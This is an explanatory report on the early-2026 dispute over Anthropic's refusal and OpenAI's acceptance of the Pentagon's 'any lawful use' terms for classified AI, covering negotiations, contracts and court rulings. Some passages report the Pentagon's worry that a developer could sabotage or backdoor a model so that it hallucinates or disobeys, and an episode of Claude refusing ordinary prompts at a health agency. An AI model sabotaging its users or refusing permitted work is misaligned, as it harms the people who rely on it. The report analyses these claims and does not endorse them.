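# OpenAI's acceptance and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms for classified AI use, February–March 2026

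## The contracts, the military's demand and the sequence of events

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, disagreed over whether a company selling an AI model to the American military may forbid some lawful uses of it in the contract. The Pentagon (formally the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted every AI supplier to allow any lawful use, so that only the law and the military's own policies would limit what the military did with a model. Anthropic accepted this standard with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making those decisions. The Pentagon refused the exceptions. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within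 hours OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that it held the same two limits and had protected them in its agreement.

Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text. It can answer questions, summarise documents and write code, and with access to other software it can carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that military users had used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

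### How the military buys and runs a model

Analysts and officers can get access to an AI model by several routes. The Pentagon can contract with the developer directly. It can buy software from a defence contractor that has built the model into its own product, which is how Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplied Claude. It can also offer models to its staff on shared platforms. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed several of these platforms, including the Maven Smart System and an Army workspace that runs on software called Ask Sage. A larger platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, as Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. Finally, the General Services Administration buys for the whole government, and in August 2025 it announced an agreement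 with Anthropic covering all three branches.

Some of the confusion in accounts of the dispute arises because a company can reach the military by one route but not another. Anthropic had a direct contract for prototypes and a separate, older presence on classified networks through Palantir, but it was not yet on GenAI.mil.

A classified network is a government computer network approved for secret information. The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 can hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Levels 6 and 7 can hold classified material, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained in a report on later contracts.

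A supplier may see little of what happens to its model inside such systems. The company behind a public chatbot can usually monitor traffic and cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but once Anthropic had delivered its model to the military or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon did not dispute this account in court, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

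A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids a customer to use a model for a stated purpose. It differs from a technical safeguard, such as training that makes a model decline certain requests or a filter that blocks them. The U.S. District Court called the restriction on the military version of Claude "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it could seek a remedy only after a breach, and only if it found out. The restriction could not prevent a breach by itself, but it still had force because a signed prohibition gives a military lawyer a reason to say no.

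Restrictions of this kind were common in 2025. When OpenAI won its first Pentagon contract that June, it said the contract required the military to follow OpenAI's usage policies (TechSpot, *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for civilian customers. As of January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

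### The July 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok model). The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks, for a range of military missions.

OpenAI's award was a prototype "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules that the Pentagon uses to try out new technology quickly. Its public record on the contracts database HigherGov, *HQ08832590012*, gives a start date of 16 June 2025, a month before the joint announcement, and a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing. At the end of March 2026 the recorded total was still about $2 million, which was one per cent of the ceiling and a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

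The public knew little about what the companies had promised to do until The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which drew on more than 400 heavily redacted pages that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Under the contracts, the Pentagon could brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI. The companies would comment on those plans, run tabletop exercises with military staff and forecast the risks of their own coming models. All four contracts named autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity as areas in which the parties would refine the models.

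All four companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to work close to the subjects over which Anthropic later broke with the Pentagon. Anthropic could still be sincere about its two exceptions, because "autonomous systems" covers far more than weapons that choose their own targets. But since all four were willing to do military work, the dispute was never about whether to do it at all.

The Pentagon and the companies then expanded the prototype agreements through amendments. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes one OpenAI amendment agreed on 6 February 2026, though OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the text released to the outlet was not the final version. OpenAI's much-discussed deal was a further amendment to its existing contract, signed on 27 February, that permitted use of its services across the military's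 classified networks.

### Why Claude was already on classified networks

Anthropic had started earlier, with American intelligence and defence agencies using Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers and that can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the two restrictions were in force.

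By February 2026, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT were available in the military's unclassified systems, but Claude was the only model in the classified ones, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic's lawyers were more cautious, writing in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model there. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had stayed out of classified work because it had not felt its safeguards were ready.

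This head start gave each side leverage over the other. Defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and the military had used it, through Palantir, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. But depending on one supplier also gave the Pentagon a strong motive to find others, and by late February it was speeding up its talks with Google and OpenAI.

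xAI was the first of the three to sign for classified use. A Defense official confirmed the agreement to Axios, which reported it on 23 February; the date of signature is not public. xAI had accepted the any lawful use standard, and administration officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to accept it too. The Pentagon could then tell Anthropic, truthfully, that one competitor had already agreed to the terms. Whether Grok could do Claude's work was another matter, and Axios called that unclear.

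### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

In the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company that it must drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, turned that position into general policy on 9 January 2026. His six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), is mostly about speed. In it he launched seven projects, from drone swarms to office software, and told the CDAO to get the newest models to troops within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend.

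Near the end of the document, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026.

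The order covers both classified and unclassified work and makes no exception for a particular use or supplier. It does not define "lawful" or provide a model clause, so negotiators had to settle the exact wording with each company. This matters when two companies describe seemingly identical terms differently. The Pentagon's press release on the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists all seven projects but omits the contract language.

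### What the two sides disagreed about

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about uses of AI that are legal but that Anthropic did not want to allow. They agreed on most other legal uses, and nobody in the dispute argued for illegal ones. One example is the analysis of commercially acquired data, which are personal records, such as phone locations or browsing histories, that the government buys from companies without a warrant. Where such purchases are legal, an "any lawful use" contract lets the military run a model over the records, but a contract that restricts mass surveillance may not, depending on its wording.

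The Pentagon held that it alone decides which functions its AI tools are safe to perform, and that no supplier may have a veto over military operations. Anthropic held that the military makes military decisions, but that a company may refuse to sell its model for uses the company considers unsafe or harmful to democracy. The U.S. District Court called the disagreement a public policy question that was not for the court to answer, and noted that everyone, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude and find another supplier.

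A usage restriction stays the same until both parties change it, but what a lawful-use clause permits can change with the law and Pentagon policy, unless the clause fixes the law at a certain date. The Pentagon writes its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. Hegseth's memorandum also provided for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" that slow AI projects, although it did not name the directive among them.

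### Dates

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from covered military contracts. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that afternoon that an agreement was emerging. He announced it late the same day, according to *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) confirms that Anthropic received formal notice of its designation on 4 March. The notice came as two letters under different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

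| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Press reports confirm xAI's agreement to put Grok on classified systems | Axios |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and sets the deadline of 27 February | U.S. District Court |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms | Amodei |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth break with Anthropic; OpenAI announces its agreement | U.S. District Court; Bloomberg Law |
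| 28 February | OpenAI publishes terms from its contract | OpenAI |
| 2 March | OpenAI publishes added wording on domestic surveillance | OpenAI |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice of its designation, dated 3 March | Amodei |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic; U.S. District Court |
| 26 March | The California court grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction | U.S. District Court |

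## Anthropic's refusal and the reasons it gave

Anthropic's lawsuit in California put much of the negotiation on the public record. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the negotiation in her rulings of March and August 2026. A court filing of 30 June also made public many of the emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, who negotiated for the Pentagon. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reviewed them for The Wall Street Journal in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*.

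### The talks from December to February

Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden administration officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had not been paying attention. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of every version of Claude, for its contractors and subcontractors as well as its own staff. Judge Lin's August ruling does not list the restrictions that Anthropic gave up in response, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every lawful national security use apart from its two remaining exceptions.

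The talks went badly from early December, when Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Amodei had said the military could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had offered an exception for missile defence.

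Michael gave the court a plainer account in a declaration of 24 March 2026. He wrote that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. This may well be the same conversation. If so, the Pentagon's main grievance grew out of an offer to be flexible. A flat prohibition gives the supplier no part in an operation, but if the supplier offers to grant exceptions, somebody has to ask for them, and in an emergency that means a phone call. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions. In Michael's example, the call would have been unnecessary if the contract had already included an exception for missile defence.

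Amodei fell ill in December, which helped delay the talks. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes a 14 January email in which Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei replied the next day with a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. Elsewhere in the emails he argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

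Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected Amodei's attempt to separate defensive from offensive weapons, writing that there was "no distinction in our world" between them. That reply is hard to reconcile with the missile example, which is persuasive because it is about defence. It suggests that Michael objected to having exceptions at all, and that no carve-out would have satisfied him at that stage. In another email he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

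By then both sides were also arguing in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Michael told reporters in early February that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and stop the department from doing "Department of War things". In their emails the two men complained about the "noise". On 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", as Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) shows. The same day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might end the relationship.

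The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro further strained relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns about the use of Claude in the raid, and the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Gioino (2026) that the relationship was under review. Judge Lin's August ruling, which does not name the operation, describes an incident of this kind in which an Anthropic executive made a remark to a military software vendor and Michael took it as questioning whether the use was proper. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Before the break, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

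### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. The fullest account is a declaration by Heck, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then said that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

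Hegseth's remark about other vendors is relevant to the comparison with OpenAI, which said three days later that it held the same two limits. He had reason to overstate the point because he wanted Anthropic to give way. Nine days earlier, an official had made a weaker claim to Axios, that one of OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

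At the end of the meeting, Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by then, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported both threats on the day of the meeting, citing a senior Pentagon official and a person familiar with the meeting.

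The Pentagon sent new contract language on the night of 25 February. Defense officials called it their final offer, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). Anthropic replied that the new language made "virtually no progress" on either exception. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon had presented the text as a compromise but added "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei wrote to Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Judge Lin's August ruling does not reproduce the clause, so this criticism rests on Anthropic's own description. The Financial Times gave a more specific account. According to Parameter's summary of it, the talks collapsed when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete wording about the analysis of bulk data.

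### Amodei's two kinds of reason

Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. He began with Anthropic's work for American defence, and wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. He wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never allowed the two uses it was refusing, so the Pentagon was asking for a change.

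He defended the surveillance exception on principle, saying that using AI for mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values" and was legal in some cases only because the law had not caught up with the technology. He defended the weapons exception mainly on reliability. Fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", he wrote, but current models were not dependable enough to run them. In interview remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved.

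As models improve, the objection to autonomous weapons should weaken, while the objection to mass surveillance should grow stronger because a better model can assemble a fuller picture of a person's life. Anthropic had offered to help with research that would weaken the weapons objection, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer. In theory, a customer could answer that objection with test results, but they would not resolve the objection to surveillance.

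Anthropic mixed the two kinds of reason. In court it also argued that Claude might retrieve far more about Americans than its user intended and so break civil liberties laws by accident, which is a worry about reliability. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that "don't exist today", which a more accurate model would not supply by itself. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", a reason that concerned the company more than the technology.

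In his refusal, Amodei wrote that he hoped to keep serving the military with both safeguards in place. If the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting operations. He said Claude would stay available on the terms Anthropic had proposed "for as long as required". He had made similar offers in private several times.

Michael responded that day by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex". The next morning he said he was open to more talks until the deadline, Quartz reported, but the two sides reached no agreement. After Hegseth announced the designation that evening, Anthropic repeated its two reasons in a shorter statement. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and promised to challenge any designation in court.

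### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's first argument is about who has the authority to decide. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces and appoints the people who run them, and Congress passes the laws that bind them all. Voters did not elect Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them if they get a decision wrong. Michael said that the Pentagon would obey the law but would "not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". Hegseth was harsher on 27 February, accusing Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

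Officials also said that the limits were unnecessary. Parnell said that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Laws and military policies already covered both subjects. On this view, a contract clause adds a second set of rules that uses unclear terms such as "mass" and "fully autonomous", and gives a private company a say in what those terms mean.

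Unclear limits are most dangerous in combat. A commander might have only minutes to decide whether the ban covers a defensive system that picks its own targets. A dispute over what a supplier's contract means could delay a lawful order, and people could die during the delay. Parnell warned of "jeopardizing critical military operations". The problem also grows with the number of suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael told the "All-In" podcast he wanted all the leading companies' models. If each company set its own red lines, officers would have to remember which model they were using before they knew what they could do with it.

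Michael's last argument, made on the same podcast, was that a developer that disapproved of the military's plans could "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate on purpose or to disobey instructions. The government made a similar argument in court, which Lawfare summarises as a concern that Anthropic might build its private view of morality into Claude through undisclosed guardrails, and so endanger troops and civilians. This worry has some basis. Nobody can inspect a large model and find everything that its training put there, so a buyer depends to some extent on the seller's good faith.

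### How well Anthropic's reply holds up

Anthropic answered that a company is not commanding anyone when it states its terms before a sale, because the customer can reject them. The word "veto" also suggests a power to stop an operation in progress, which Anthropic did not have because it could not see the military's prompts or switch Claude off.

The Pentagon was right to speak of a veto in a weaker sense. A restriction that military lawyers respect could block a lawful operation without anyone contacting Anthropic. The Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere also helped less than usual in February 2026, because the classified systems had no other model ready to take over. Amodei's offer to keep Claude running during a transition reduced this problem but did not remove it, because the two exceptions would have stayed in force.

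There is little evidence that the exceptions had harmed anyone. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, they had not affected "a single government mission". Anthropic could not check this, but the Pentagon could, and it had a strong reason to show the court an example. The Pentagon's lawyers pointed to the executive's remark about an operation and to a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In neither case did a usage restriction stop a military operation. The Pentagon could fairly answer that it should not have to wait for a disaster before changing a contract.

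Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon did not want the two uses supports Anthropic's case as much as the Pentagon's. If the military had no such plans, a clause ruling them out would hardly have restricted it. The Pentagon's best response is that unclear clauses also prohibit things it does want to do, and that other suppliers would ask for clauses of their own. Amodei denied that the law made the clauses redundant. He reminded Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance, which "all lawful uses" would therefore include.

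The sabotage argument is the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into use, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's lawyers argued that a loss of trust set Anthropic apart. But a company planning to sabotage the military would have more reason to sign the contract quietly than to argue about two clauses for months.

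Judges have disagreed about how much of this a court should second-guess. Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the designation under a separate statute on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority attributed the exclusion instead to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. It held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

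### Whether the two threats contradict each other

Amodei called the threats of 24 February "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Judge Lin agreed that they were inconsistent.

The two threats are consistent as bargaining moves, because Hegseth offered them as alternatives. A customer can tell a supplier that it will either force a sale on its own terms or stop buying. A product can also be both essential and risky. An army that depends on fuel from a refinery whose owner it distrusts might consider both seizing the refinery and finding another. One official described the Pentagon's position to Axios in similar terms, saying that it was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

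The two threats depend on conflicting beliefs about Claude. The statute that Judge Lin considered defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would have kept the model in those systems and given its supplier a new grievance. An official who really feared sabotage would not want to force Anthropic to supply the model. The refinery comparison fails here because an army can run a seized refinery without its owner, while the Pentagon would still have needed Anthropic to train each new version of Claude.

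The terms of the ultimatum raise the same doubt. Hegseth said that Anthropic could avoid designation by accepting all lawful uses. Yet the government later told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance, regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the danger, signing on 27 February would not have removed it. Signing would have given little protection against sabotage even if, as the government could argue, it showed good faith.

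Officials' next actions also fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. Trump and Hegseth gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. This alone proves little, because Claude may have been too deeply embedded to remove at once.

On 2 March, Michael signed off a four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk the next day, and his letter reached it on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract. He said he had gone over it with the Pentagon's lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He appears to have attached revised wording, which he hoped would work because he was "running out of time". The email shows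 that Michael was still willing to buy Claude two days after he signed off the memorandum, though it does not prove that the Pentagon was ready to accept both exceptions.

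## OpenAI's agreement and the reasons it gave

OpenAI was already expanding its work for the Pentagon when Anthropic's talks collapsed. Contract documents give two dates for that expansion, 6 and 27 February. Evidence for the days in between comes from OpenAI executives and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### How the agreement came about

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI spent months deliberating over whether its employees would accept a military deployment. The deployment would be on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", the same terms it sought from Anthropic. OpenAI agreed, announcing on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the platform and describing the built-in safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses". It therefore accepted the disputed standard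 more than two weeks before Anthropic's deadline, though only for tasks such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts. ChatGPT did not reach the platform until August, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026).

Three days before that announcement, on 6 February, OpenAI and the government had signed a document accepting an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon disowned the contract text that The Intercept received, but they objected to its wording and not to this date. The classified deal began later, with the amendment of 27 February.

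In a public question session on X on 28 February, Altman said that talks about unclassified work had begun "many months ago" and that OpenAI had turned down classified deals that Anthropic took, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. He said that the classified talks "shifted into high gear" only in the last week of February, that the Pentagon had made no threats, and that its officials were "genuinely surprised" by OpenAI's willingness.

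The more exact dates come from *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* (Frenkel, Metz and Barnes), which drew on interviews with a dozen unnamed people who knew about the negotiations. By their account, Altman spoke to Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. Within a day they had a rough framework under which OpenAI would allow all lawful purposes and could put its own technical guardrails on its models. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) describes this as the start of Altman's talks. Axios had already reported on 23 February that the Pentagon was speeding up its discussions with OpenAI, so Altman probably joined discussions that were already under way.

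On the evening of 26 February, Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he hoped for a contract that would cover any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and he gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of the excluded uses. This wording bases the limits on the law and on where the model runs. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even where the law allowed the use, so the two companies could name the same red lines and still want different contracts.

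Altman also wrote that OpenAI would hold more meetings with its safety teams the next day "before we decide what to do". If Frenkel and colleagues are right, he and Michael had a framework by about that time. This is compatible with Altman's message, because a framework is not a final decision, but employees may well have thought the talks were at an earlier stage. Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, reported Altman's position on 27 February, some hours before Anthropic's deadline.

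That afternoon, just after Trump's order against Anthropic, Altman told a staff meeting that a deal was emerging. According to Goldman, who relied on a person present and a summary of the meeting, Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack (its model training, filters and monitoring). He said the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused, and was willing to name OpenAI's red lines in the contract. OpenAI had not yet signed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman tells staff at an all-hands that OpenAI is negotiating* (2026).

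Michael and Altman were still settling details by phone at 10 p.m., Frenkel and colleagues reported, and Altman then announced the agreement on X. Some coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, still described the contract as unsigned. The amendment that The Intercept later obtained is dated 27 February. Reporters were probably repeating what had been true that afternoon, and the two sides signed late that night.

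### Why OpenAI said it signed

OpenAI published its reasons on 28 February. It wrote that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. Anthropic agreed, so this reason explains why OpenAI wanted military work but not why it accepted terms that Anthropic refused.

OpenAI's next reason was that its safeguards were now ready for classified work, after it had been "working hard" on them. The post does not identify a test they had passed or a date when they became ready. In the question session extracts in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, Altman instead emphasized that OpenAI had long planned to do only unclassified work, and then found the Pentagon "flexible on what we needed". By his account, the main change in late February was in what the Pentagon would accept.

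Altman also argued, much as the Pentagon did, that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would switch off its model if the government broke the contract's rules, but not because the company disagreed with a lawful military decision. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that the idea of AI companies acting as if they outranked the government "terrified" Altman. He said a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable would terrify him too.

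This deference had a limit, because OpenAI kept control over which requests its models refuse. A model that refuses a lawful request obstructs an officer more directly than a contract clause does. Axios had expected the Pentagon to resist OpenAI's proposals on the grounds that such control gave a private company too much influence, but the Pentagon accepted them. Perhaps it objected mainly to written bans on lawful uses, or did not expect many refusals.

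OpenAI denied that it had signed for the money, putting the deal's value at "a few million $" against yearly revenue of more than $20 billion. The procurement record supports the small figure. HigherGov shows a change that extended the prototype agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. But OpenAI's commercial interest was larger than the immediate payment, because the award's ceiling was far higher and a company that replaced Claude on classified networks would be well placed to win later contracts. OpenAI declined to tell Bloomberg Law whether its models would take over Anthropic's work.

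### The third red line and the layers of protection

OpenAI listed three red lines to Anthropic's two. The first two covered mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The third barred the use of its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", such as "social credit", a system in which a government scores people on their behaviour. Altman had included this limit in his memo of 26 February, before the agreement drew criticism.

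The contract clause is narrower than the red line. It bars the model from taking over a high-stakes decision only if law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human approval. A scoring system with serious consequences for people could therefore fall outside the clause, although one aimed at Americans might breach the surveillance terms. The wording OpenAI added on 2 March dealt only with surveillance. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans later told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three limits.

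OpenAI argued that the contract was only one layer of protection. It would also run its own safety stack, keep its models in the cloud and off devices in the field, and involve staff with security clearances. It said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, defended that comparison in the question session. She said that Anthropic's classified models ran with reduced or removed guardrails, which left usage policies as their main safeguard, and that such policies "are not a guarantee of anything" on their own. This is a reasonable criticism of Anthropic's existing arrangement, since the company could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude. But OpenAI was comparing its new deal with Anthropic's old one, and a contract with more safeguards can still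 allow a use that another contract forbids.

### Whether Anthropic could have had the same terms

In his announcement, Altman asked the Pentagon "to offer these same terms to all AI companies". OpenAI wrote the next day that it had also asked the government to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. In the question session, Altman went further, saying that OpenAI had "negotiated to make sure similar terms would be offered" to other companies and that its terms "would now be available" to Anthropic.

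There is better public evidence for the request than for the guarantee. The clauses that OpenAI published contain no promise to other companies. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reported on 2 March that Altman was still pushing for Anthropic to get the same terms, which he probably would not have needed to do if the offer was already open. A Pentagon official told Axios that the department was always willing to have a "reasonable discussion", and accused Anthropic of refusing one because of "personal vendettas".

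When someone asked Altman whether he had accepted the terms that Anthropic rejected, he answered, "No, we had some different ones." An under secretary of state gave a different impression in posts that the commenter quantumwannabe copied to Hacker News. The official discussed guardrails that refer to existing legal constraints and wrote that this was "a compromise offered to—and rejected by—Anthropic". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, identified the official as Jeremy Lewin and concluded that OpenAI seemed to have accepted language that Anthropic considered meaningless. Lewin noted that the decision was the Pentagon's, not his. He was also describing a way of writing limits that could produce many different clauses.

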